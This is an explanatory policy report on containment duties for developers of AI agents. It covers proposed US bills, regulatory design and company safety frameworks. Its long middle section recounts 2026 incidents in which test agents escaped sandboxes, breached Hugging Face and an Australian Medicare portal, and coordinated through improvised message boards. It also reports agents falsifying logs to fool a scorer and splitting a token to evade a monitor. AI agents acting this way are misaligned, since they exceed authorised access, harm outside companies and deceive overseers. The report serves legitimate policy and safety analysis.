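# Containment duties for developers of autonomous AI agents: the laws, bills and company commitments, and how compliance would be judged

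## What containment means and the ways a law can require it

A containment duty legally requires a company that develops AI agents to keep them within set limits, and to detect and stop them when they exceed those limits. An autonomous agent is an AI model connected to software that lets it pursue a goal over many steps using tools, accounts and networks. Containment is the set of measures that keep an agent to what it is allowed to do. An escape is any action an agent takes on a system or resource without permission, whether or not it causes harm.

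In July 2026, OpenAI models used a software flaw to leave their test environment and then entered the internal systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their own agents had hacked companies during tests, according to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*. Members of Congress responded with several bills, but none had become law by early December 2026. The European Union and some US states already had laws relevant to containment. The bills differ in what they would require developers to do and in what regulators would have to find out to enforce them.

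### Agents and chatbots

*It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), by the law firm Dickinson Wright, explains that an agent takes a goal, breaks it into steps and carries them out. It logs into applications, writes and runs code, sends emails and moves data, sometimes for hours with nobody watching. A chatbot, by contrast, answers a question and waits for the next one. Because an agent works inside accounts and systems, it needs credentials, the passwords and keys that open them.

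A chatbot's developer can filter its answers for dangerous content, and the reader still decides whether to act on them. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) treat the loss of that human decision as the point where legal responsibility becomes difficult. When a system only analyses and presents information, a human makes the final decision, at least in theory (they concede that people may come to approve whatever the machine suggests). With an agent, the user keeps "goal autonomy", the choice of what to achieve, but hands over "solution autonomy", the choice of how to achieve it, which is where the unexpected actions come from.

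Suppose a company asks a coding agent to fix a fault in one repository, which holds a program's files and the history of their changes. The agent may edit only that repository, but it runs commands, many of which no human has reviewed. *Sandlock* (2026), a paper on a tool for confining such agents, lists some of the risks: a command deletes files by mistake, the agent reads a key that opens other machines, or a script contacts an attacker's server. A filter on the agent's language would catch little of this, because the words of a delete command are the same whether the folder is inside the repository or outside it. The limits have to apply to the files, accounts and connections that the agent can reach.

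### The five parts of a containment framework

A containment framework is a developer's documented and maintained set of rules for setting, enforcing, checking and restoring those limits. It has five parts.

*Authorised scope* is the statement of which systems, data and credentials an agent may use for a task, what actions it may take and how long it may run. The coding agent's scope might be one repository and its tests, with no outside accounts and a two-hour limit. Many agents run without any such statement. Sidik and Rokach (2026), in *Beyond Static Sandboxing*, describe how agents built on OpenClaw and similar open-source software get every available tool by default, so an agent asked to summarise a text can also run commands and use credentials. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two ways to refine the scope: OpenAI's guidance prohibits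 some actions and requires fresh human approval for others, while Google's would adjust permissions to the task.

*Isolation and permissions* enforce the scope with technical barriers. The usual barrier is a sandbox, which *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes as an environment with a restricted view of files, bounded network access and no credentials unless someone explicitly grants them. The coding agent would work on a machine that holds a copy of the one repository and can connect only to a server of approved software packages. A single unfiltered channel to the outside makes the protection incomplete.

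*Monitoring* means recording and examining what the agent does while it works, so that someone learns of an escape in time to act. If the coding agent tries to open a file of passwords, an alarm should go off even if the sandbox refuses the request. The International Bar Association reports that, after the summer's incidents, Anthropic built a tool that scans a model's actions and blocks anything that looks like an attempt to escape or exploit the test environment.

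*Stopping* is the ability to slow, suspend or shut down an agent. SC Media's *AI kill switch legislation proposed amid concerns over rogue agents* reports experts' advice that a stop must cover the whole system as well as the core model. The coding agent may have started background jobs or hold a login that stays valid after the model stops, so a proper stop also ends those jobs and cancels the login.

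*Response with governance* covers what people do after an escape and who has the authority to do it. If the coding agent has copied a key, a named manager replaces it, warns the owner of any system the key opens, has the cause investigated and decides when the agent may run again. Most regulated companies are already familiar with this part. Reed and colleagues found the same four stages in all the regulatory systems they examined, from data protection to UK financial services: identify risks, put safeguards in place, monitor for failure, and improve the safeguards. They also argue that supervision after the fact no longer manages risk well when the AI is autonomous, which is a reason for a framework to rely more on isolation and monitoring than an ordinary compliance programme would.

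### Who carries the duty, and at what stage

The developer trains the model, but another business, often called the deployer or operator, may run the agent and give it accounts to use. Reed and colleagues point out that developers know their models' limitations and known failure modes but not how the models will be used, while those who use an agent know its use but may not know its failure modes. Putting the whole burden on one party would make it liable for things it can neither see nor control. In the example, the developer can build in a reliable stop, but only the business can decide which repository the agent should touch. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* draws the same conclusion from the spread of openly available agents, whose developers cannot enforce limits alone. Contracts can assign responsibility to one party regardless of who has control.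 Dickinson Wright reports that one large provider's commercial terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes.

A test can involve another company that hosts the machines or network on which a developer tries out its model. This host may control the isolation while the developer controls the model. The supply chain described by Reed and colleagues runs from developer to deployer to user to recipient (whoever experiences the result) and doesn't include a test host. The omission matters because the escapes that Anthropic and Meta disclosed followed a mistake in test setup that gave the agents internet access they should not have had. A law addressed to "developers" has to settle whether a developer is responsible when a host makes this kind of mistake.

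When a duty begins matters as much as whom it covers. It can begin during internal use, when a developer runs a model in its own training, testing and research, or at release, when outsiders get access. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill, would apply to a company only if it makes the system available to outside users and earns at least $500 million a year from it, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. By that summary, the bill would seem not to cover a model that a company uses only internally. Yet an "internal-only research model" was the main driver of the Hugging Face breach, according to Dickinson Wright's summary of OpenAI's account.

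### Four ways to write the duty

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort regulation by the stage of a firm's work at which it applies. Technology-based rules apply when the firm acts, and specify equipment or methods. Performance-based rules apply to the output, and specify a result. Management-based rules apply at the planning stage, and require the firm to study its own risks and write its own rules for controlling them. They argue that the best choice depends on how hard it is for government to measure results and on how similar firms are to one another and over time. A performance rule is practical if results are easy to measure, and a technology rule is practical if firms are alike and their technology is stable. The case for management-based regulation is strongest when neither condition holds.

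A law can impose a containment duty by prescribing a control, requiring an outcome or requiring a process. Governments can also reserve the power to permit or halt a model.

#### Prescribed controls

A law can name the containment measure itself. The AI Kill Switch Act would require large developers to keep the ability to stop a model from processing new requests, cut off users, reduce its computing power, disable individual capabilities or shut it down. A second House bill, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would create security standards for companies (Sabin, 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*).

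For this to work, the regulator must know that the measure is effective at every firm covered by the rule and will stay effective. An opinion article, Common Dreams' *Congress Should Regulate What AI Agents Can Do*, argues that permissions at least are easy to check, since a system either can or cannot reach a protected database. That is an advantage over rules that depend on how intelligent a model is. But such a check covers only the permissions as configured, and the agents in the July breach got out through a software vulnerability that no list of permissions would have shown.

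*Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) argues against prescriptive rules as the main strategy for regulating AI, because the technology is too varied and changes too fast for a regulator to know in advance which actions to require. It accepts narrow prescriptions where good practice is obvious. A requirement that developers be able to shut a model down probably qualifies, but a detailed sandbox design written into statute probably does not, because it could be out of date before anyone enforced it.

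#### Outcome duties

Compliance with an outcome duty depends on what happened, or on whether the company took reasonable care, whatever method it used. The AI Agent Accountability Act, a Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would make developers civilly and criminally liable for failing to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* notes that the bill also covers operators, under a separate test.

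Holding a developer liable after an escape doesn't require anyone to choose the right technology in advance. But someone must notice the escape and trace it to a company, and a court must know what a careful developer would have done. These conditions may not be met. When an attack in May 2026 forced RubyGems, a registry of software packages, to pause new signups, outside researchers linked it to OpenAI agents only later, according to Dickinson Wright; OpenAI has said that it is investigating. Severe events are also rare, so a clean record is weak evidence that a developer's containment works. Coglianese and Lazer make this point about chemical plants, where serious accidents are improbable and no simple test can show that a site handles its chemicals safely.

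#### Process duties

A process duty requires a developer to write, publish and follow a framework, but largely lets the developer choose what goes in it. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) gives the case for this approach: many AI safety practices are immature, developers are best placed to improve them, and fixed rules would discourage investment in better ones. It also warns that market incentives will probably lead developers to spend too little on safety.

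Coglianese and Lazer model that conflict. Let Cp be the cost of planning and M the firm's gain or loss from carrying out its plan. The firm learns M only after it has planned, and beforehand it expects E(M). Without a law, the firm plans if E(M) is greater than Cp, and carries out the plan if M turns out to be positive. The law can add a penalty for not planning, a penalty for not following through, or both.

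- If planning looks unprofitable in advance but the plan would pay for itself, a penalty for not planning is enough. Massachusetts relied on this when it required users of toxic chemicals to plan reductions but not to make them. In one survey about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified.
- If the firm would plan anyway but the plan turns out to cost more than it brings in, the law has to enforce the follow-through.
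- If neither step pays, the law has to enforce both. Coglianese and Lazer think this is the most common case.

If a regulator enforces only the duty to carry out measures that planning identifies, it can discourage firms from planning. Suppose a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal a saving of $1 million, which makes planning worth $100,000 in expectation. If there is also a 10% chance that planning will reveal a measure that benefits only the public, and the regulator would make the firm spend $2 million on it, the expected value falls to minus $100,000 and the firm is better off not planning. An AI developer may face a similar incentive, because studying how its agents might escape could show that it ought to slow its own training runs, while much of the harm from an escape would fall on outsiders. A process duty for containment therefore probably needs penalties both for failing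 to plan and for failing to act on the plan.

It also needs a regulator that can tell a good plan from a poor one. US food safety rules, which require processors to identify hazards and set their own control points, have a mixed record. Coglianese and Crum cite research that found less foodborne illness after the rules came in. But three years into the programme for fish, most processors' plans still did not comply. Inspectors came once a year, and in about half of the visits the product line they had picked was not running. Meat plants had inspectors on site continuously, but they could check only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was sound. Officials in the two largest inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review all the plans, and AI companies replace their models far more often than that. Fiona Phillips, a lawyer quoted by the International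 Bar Association, doubts that governments have the same technical expertise as the developers they would be checking.

#### Permission and emergency orders

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) proposed that governments might license the deployment of the most capable models, and potentially their development. A licensing authority needs enough staff to judge beforehand whether containment will hold. Canada approves fish processors' safety plans in advance, while the US Food and Drug Administration, which has fewer resources, reviews them afterwards. Coglianese and Lazer add that advance approval does not remove the need for later inspections.

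To use an emergency order, the government needs to know less beforehand but must learn much faster when something goes wrong. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Homeland Security secretary could order a model restricted or shut down after determining that an incident had occurred. One possible trigger, Anadolu Agency notes, is an AI system that conceals its actions from monitoring, which the company might be slow to discover. Under a draft bill from Anthropic, an independent evaluator would be responsible for detecting dangers and would have 72 hours to report one to the Commerce Department, which would then take the evidence to a federal judge, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, which draws on a Politico report. In both cases, the government would depend on people with access to the company's systems to learn of the danger.

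#### A comparison with biological containment

Biosafety law, an older field, combines these forms. The eCFR's *§ 73.12 Biosafety*, a US federal regulation on dangerous pathogens and toxins, requires a laboratory to write a biosafety plan in proportion to the risk, which is a process duty. The laboratory must submit the plan to register with the government, which is a form of permission. The regulation also requires procedures "sufficient to contain" the organism, a standard of result that a well-written plan alone does not meet. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Biosafety/Biocontainment Plan Guidance* lets laboratories work from other comparable guidelines, though the programme still inspects them. The comparison with AI is limited because the regulation covers listed organisms whose hazards a plan can describe in advance, while a developer may not know what a new model can do until it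 has run it.

### What it takes to maintain a framework

The biosafety rule also shows that a law can require more than a written plan. A laboratory must review its plan every year, test it in a drill at least once a year, and revise it as necessary after any drill or incident. Some changes need new approval before work continues. In UC San Diego's *NIH Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, these include a higher hazard, a new procedure and a new location. For an AI developer, the equivalents would be a more capable model, a new tool or a new test host. Without such updates, a plan no longer matches the work it covers, which Coglianese and Crum call "risk management decay".

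A law that requires developers to maintain a framework also has to explicitly require them to follow it. The Massachusetts statute did not require firms to comply with their own plans. If a containment law had the same gap, a developer could promise to test its agents on isolated machines and then run them on connected ones without breaking the law.

Records let an outsider check either point. For an agent, they would include the scope in force on a given day, who changed a permission and why, what the monitoring flagged, and how long it took to stop the agent. A developer would need the same material for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. But the company under inspection keeps the records. Coglianese and Lazer cite a critic of the food rules who warned that firms have little reason not to falsify their records unless the law protects whistleblowers.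 Software can log an agent's actions automatically, which removes some of the opportunity for falsification, provided the log is outside the agent's authorised scope.

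## The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face and the other escapes of that year

The agents that broke into Hugging Face left extensive records, and two reports draw on them. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* both came out on 26 August 2026. METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another research group, spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts of agent runs.

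METR took no payment, but OpenAI chose the dates for the investigation, supplied the data and could redact non-public information. Nearly all the material is from 7 to 13 July. The agreed questions did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its handling of the incident, so the company's own account is almost the only source on those matters and on most of what happened before July.

### The test

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. Each agent had to break into a target program and bring back a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. The instructions allowed it to use only one specified vulnerability. The agents ran in sandboxes with no direct internet access, but they could install software through Artifactory, a package server that OpenAI hosted and all the agents shared. OpenAI ran the test without the filters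 that block dangerous cyber requests in its products, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability.

Many of the tasks probably had no solution. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and METR cites an estimate by the benchmark's creators that 30–40% of the targets cannot be attacked in the intended way. Agents given these tasks looked for other ways to pass. About 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another were among the unsolved 198.

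### Two months of warnings

By OpenAI's account, agents were already exceeding their authorised scope in May, during training runs. On 8 May an agent that could not finish a spreadsheet task offline tried and failed to break into the package server. On 12 May another agent left a note on the server asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the server as a message board although OpenAI had intended them to work alone. On 13 May, eight weeks before the breach, an agent escaped onto Hugging Face's systems, where it searched for a file using a user's login token that it had found exposed online.

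By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through a flaw in the package server. Around that time, an OpenAI team saw both the message board and the forbidden internet access, but the tests continued.

A month later, on 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the server. An alarm went off the next day. Responders traced the activity to the test and found the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. It continued until the volume of activity crashed the server late on 4 July.

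This time responders found the administrator-level break-in. They took the server offline, rebuilt it without the shared password and told the vendor about the flaw. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not know how significant the message board was, and testing resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some of them could have led to an earlier response.

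### From the sandbox to Hugging Face

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the new round. The first runs that METR examined began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. OpenAI's timeline shows that an agent reached a public website at six minutes past midnight. The repairs had closed one flaw in the package server, but the agents had found another.

By that evening the agents had a new message board. Roughly 1,200 of them used it over the next five days, and METR counts more than 70,000 messages and files. A few became coordinators and handed out assignments. Some risked failing their own task to run experiments because the results might help the others.

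On 10 July an agent found 14 working login tokens for Hugging Face in a public dataset and posted them to the board. Early the next morning the same agent extracted internal credentials from a Hugging Face server, and at about 16:00 agents began running their own commands on the company's machines. In under 13 hours they went from one compromised process to administrator-level access across several groups of servers. They eventually ran code on 41 of the processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

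According to METR, about 700 agents took part in the attack. Around 95% ran on a research model that OpenAI used only internally, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same time. METR doesn't know why, though it thinks an outside process probably ended their runs. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

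### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face was the first to detect the intrusion into its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that the company's monitoring system, which uses language models to sort real alarms from noise, flagged the break-in. The company said that an autonomous agent system was responsible, that it did not know which model the system used, and that it had reported the matter to law enforcement. It first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but they refused the material as dangerous, so it used an openly available model instead. It later reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents.

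On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. Two days later an alarm alerted OpenAI to activity on its own research systems, where agents had gained control of part of its cloud infrastructure. Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alarm. They found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as the moment when OpenAI discovered that it was responsible. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of the credentials and had come across the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation.

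OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day, nine days after its agents first extracted Hugging Face's internal credentials. It told the public on 21 July.

### Where the accounts differ

In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That seems to give the team too much credit because, according to the August timeline, the internal alarm came three days after Hugging Face's disclosure and concerned different activity, on OpenAI's own machines.

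According to both August reports, the breach took place during an evaluation. But the behaviour that led to it seems to have developed in training. OpenAI found that one of the research model's training runs had rewarded agents for probing systems outside their task, and that the probing increased as the run went on. Some of the agents in the July test had also trained during the weeks when the first message board was open. A containment rule that covered only evaluations would therefore have applied to the breach but not to the training in which the behaviour probably developed.

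OpenAI and METR disagree about the models' motive. In July OpenAI said the models broke in to obtain test solutions, and Fortune (2026) reported the same. OpenAI's August report still describes the agents as looking for answers. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. They had already found a way to produce the correct flag for any task, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it and fail them for cheating. They hoped other test runs stored on Hugging Face would show them how to get around the check.

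In fact, OpenAI had not set up any such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had. METR's explanation is more convincing for most of the attack, because agents that already had the answers had little reason to steal them. A weakness of METR's explanation is that it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read much of the material because there was so much of it.

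In METR's transcripts, agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical, and joined because it might help the group. This is evidence against what Fortune also suggested, that the agents may not have regarded what they did as cheating.

The reports also conflict on whether the logs are reliable. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it evaluated, in which an agent had falsified part of the record of its own commands. All were small tests, apparently meant to fool the scorer and not human reviewers. OpenAI states that no such attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, because OpenAI supplied the transcripts METR read. The conflict matters for any law that would rely on a developer's records.

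### The failures, part by part

The agents' *authorised scope* was clear about the attack method, but their permissions did not match that scope. They built the first message board with the ordinary password that OpenAI had given them for installing software, without exploiting any flaw. Some agents ran for days, and OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they could work on a task.

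The test environment's isolation depended too heavily on one shared server. OpenAI repaired the server in early July but left its route to the internet in place, and within two days a second unknown flaw made that route usable again. After the breach, OpenAI removed the server from the test environment.

*Monitoring* produced alarms on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, all about OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI's report mentions no alarm about the attack on Hugging Face while it was under way. The company had tools that checked a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had used them mostly on internal coding agents and not on research tests. OpenAI now says the current version of these tools would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be right, but the company made it itself, when it already knew what to look for.

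The first failure in *stopping* came on 27 June, when staff chose not to end the run. Later shutdowns were slow. OpenAI reported that the research model's whole family was shut down by 23 July, but it then found another copy in use and shut that down on 29 July. In August it was still developing a tool to find and halt tests across the company.

The weakest part was probably *response with governance*. Staff treated the events of early July as a server break-in, and they fixed the server and restarted the tests before those in charge understood what the agents had been doing with it. A requirement to find out why agents had left their scope before running them again would have applied directly to the decision of 7 July, although no rule can guarantee that a sandbox has no unknown flaws.

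### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, while the message board was still active, another OpenAI agent entered Australian government systems. Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) describes the agent's assignment as a health research task. UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*, which summarizes ABC reporting, states that the access occurred during the training of experimental models. These accounts can both be true, since training consists of such tasks.

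The agent visited three government websites and opened private files containing general Medicare data, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's own review found no access to patient records, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*.

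The harm appears to have been small, but the notice was very late. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the dates from emails tabled in parliament. The access happened on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI had logged it by 12 August and emailed a low-level public government inbox on 10 September, where officials noticed the message a day later. The deputy prime minister had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the government received formal notice.

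A parliamentary committee on AI, set up in August, took up the case. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to the committee in October and said the company would support mandatory reporting of such incidents. The committee then sent the prime minister early advice, summarised in Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). The committee recommended putting independent experts inside the leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, and giving the security agencies early access to new models. Its final report was due at the end of November.

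In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate rapid review, including deadlines for reporting incidents and a new regulator with powers to penalise companies and evaluate models. It will also consider a criminal offence of failing to prevent serious harm by an AI system. Computertrends reports that the legislation is planned for 2027. Police had not opened an investigation into the June access because nobody had formally reported a crime. HeadTopics reports that OpenAI is not expected to face consequences.

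### Escapes during outside testing, and a stop that failed

Models from Anthropic, Meta and Google also escaped during outside testing. The agents that breached Hugging Face had to find a flaw in their enclosure, whereas a setup mistake had left the internet accessible in the Anthropic and Meta tests. Checking the connections before testing might have prevented those escapes, but probably not the Hugging Face breach. METR adds that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards during incidents, so the behaviour is not unique to OpenAI's models.

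In another OpenAI incident, on 20 September, an automated stop reportedly failed. Less than a month earlier, OpenAI had said it was building a system to end tests automatically when staff did not answer an alarm. A law that requires developers to have a stop would also need to require them to test it regularly.

### What a drafter has to allow for

OpenAI first called the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack a "pre-release model", then corrected this on 28 July, saying it was a research prototype that the company had not planned to release. The agents that regained administrator control of the package server on 19 July ran on a different unreleased model. A duty that begins when a model goes on sale would have covered only the small share of the July agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and even those were in an internal test.

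Test settings also differ from the products a regulator would most easily examine. In early experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and surrounding software it uses in its products could cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. If that result holds, a regulator who inspected the commercial version would learn little about how the same model behaves in a research test with its safeguards off.

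Outside companies were both suppliers and victims in these cases. The flawed package server was another firm's software, running on OpenAI's machines. The agents also took over a program that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud service, and used it as a base for the attack. Modal says its own platform was not compromised. A duty to notify "the affected company" would leave unclear whether OpenAI had to tell Modal, the customer or both.

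A notice deadline would do little to speed up detection. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, nine days after the intrusion began, so it would have met almost any deadline that ran from its own discovery. In the Medicare case, about 54 days passed before OpenAI logged the access, and at least another 29 before it wrote to the government. A reporting deadline could have shortened the second delay, but to shorten the first, a law would have to require monitoring good enough to detect the escape.

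## What developers have committed to do

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote most of their containment rules after the July breach. Their earlier frameworks focused more on how dangerous a model's abilities were than on which systems its agents could reach. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes the older approach, in which a developer tests a model's full abilities during training, before deployment and afterwards, and commits to halting development or deployment if its safeguards are too weak to manage the risks.

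### Frameworks built around capability

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) sets two capability levels. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must sufficiently reduce that risk before deploying it. A model at the Critical level could open new routes to severe harm. The framework requires safeguards during development only at the Critical level, and it requires them whether or not OpenAI plans a release. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

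OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement abilities. It puts the abilities most closely related to escape, "Long-range Autonomy" and "Undermining Safeguards", on a separate list for research because the company was still developing tests for them. A model could therefore become skilled at evading its monitors without crossing any threshold, unless its hacking ability alone was high enough.

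On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it was developing. It slowed Astra's development, as the framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists the controls OpenAI began to apply, including isolated test environments and restricted network access. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that Astra was the first model the company had placed at the Critical level. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack had therefore never triggered the framework's rule for models in development.

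In May 2026, OpenAI published another framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for legal compliance. It covers models the company has deployed externally, and internal models only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight.

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* adds public goals for security, safeguards against misuse, alignment (making models behave as intended) and policy. The company also issues a risk report every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The August report discusses an internal model that Anthropic has no plans to release, so these reports also cover internal use.

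*All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, quotes Google DeepMind's framework, under which bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council review and approve a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold. That provision doesn't specify what the plan must contain.

### Scope and isolation

Anthropic developed its rules on authorised scope in response to its own incidents. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets them out for organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Every prompt should state the targets, the permitted actions and the network limits. It should phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet"), because factual claims may be false. In the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July, the instructions said Claude had no internet access when it did. Anthropic thinks this may have led the model to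 question whether the systems it found were real.

Testers should also confirm that each task has a solution, because agents given an impossible task often look for workarounds. OpenAI's July test would probably have failed that check, since 198 of its tasks had never been solved.

These practices partly settle who is responsible when another company hosts a test. By default, the sandbox should connect only to the model, and the tester should verify this before every evaluation. Before a run, the tester should also have the model try to break out, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. Anthropic follows the practices internally and has asked all these organisations to commit to them, but the testers check their own configurations.

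OpenAI's firmest promise is on isolation. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, commits the company to training frontier models with no live internet access. OpenAI runs them in restricted sandboxes on virtual machines, inside a network cut off from the internet. Teams of its strongest models continuously try to escape, reach the internet or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. The July message board began with that kind of contact between agents. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the compromise of a single workload or supporting service must not be enough to give an agent internet access, a design rule the shared package server would have failed.

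The internet ban applies to research. Once employees start using a model for practical work, they can give it access to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. OpenAI acknowledges that the risk rises at that point and relies more on monitoring and the model's own behaviour.

To measure that behaviour, OpenAI built tests from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, with nearby security systems as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to attack the bait in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. But less than a month after publishing that result, OpenAI shelved Astra's planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's researchers had found the new model went ahead without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools even when this might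 be unsafe. A good result for one model is therefore weak evidence about the next. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that in October OpenAI made faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its published guidelines for model behaviour, but conceded that current models do not fully follow them.

Anthropic has also tried to find out why agents leave their scope. It deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked internal and outside systems. Neither the model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly. The test supports a link between faulty training tasks and escapes, though another AI model simulated every system the agents attacked.

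Anthropic had already acted on this concern in April, when it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems. It reinstated the flagged environments only after repairs. But human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and faulty tasks stayed in training longer.

### Monitoring and stopping

A monitor that judges one action at a time can miss an escape made of small steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that split a login token in two and rebuilt it later, so that a scanner for whole tokens would miss it. The company paused employees' access to the model and built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions. When OpenAI replayed earlier sessions, the new safeguards caught considerably more misconduct, and the company judged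 the actions they missed to be low in severity.

OpenAI published that account on 20 July, the day it realised its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The monitor covered employees' use of one model, while the breach came from research tests.

In August OpenAI extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards) and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Detectors read the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. Staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running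 the monitored models.

In September, an OpenAI model in training escaped by using a faulty setting in DNS, the internet's address system, to reach an outside chatbot. The monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and an employee began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But the run did not stop automatically, and staff were confused about whether it should have. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that they shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI met its detection target but apparently not its 30-minute rule for pausing, both of which it had announced about a month earlier.

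In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Each job gets an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission before producing output. When someone ends a job, the system refuses its later requests, though the refusals can take up to 35 seconds to begin because earlier permissions are stored temporarily. If Control Room fails, the system refuses every request.

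The 35 seconds begin when Control Room receives the order to stop, so the system does not shorten the time people take to decide. The system also controls only the model's output, and CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the surrounding research process may continue. CIOL adds that OpenAI has not disclosed independent test results or how often it has used the system.

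After the summer's incidents, Anthropic built a classifier for its cyber evaluations, a small model trained to recognise a type of behaviour. It blocks an escape attempt before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also put a modified version into higher-risk training environments, designed so that training would not teach the model being trained to evade it. For most other internal use of agents, Anthropic relies on monitoring after the event.

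### Response and who decides

In November OpenAI committed to a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. The company is less firm about who checks these decisions, saying that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review them, with oversight from a board committee.

Neither company's August post sets a deadline for telling an outside organisation that an agent has entered its systems. OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by late October, according to Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

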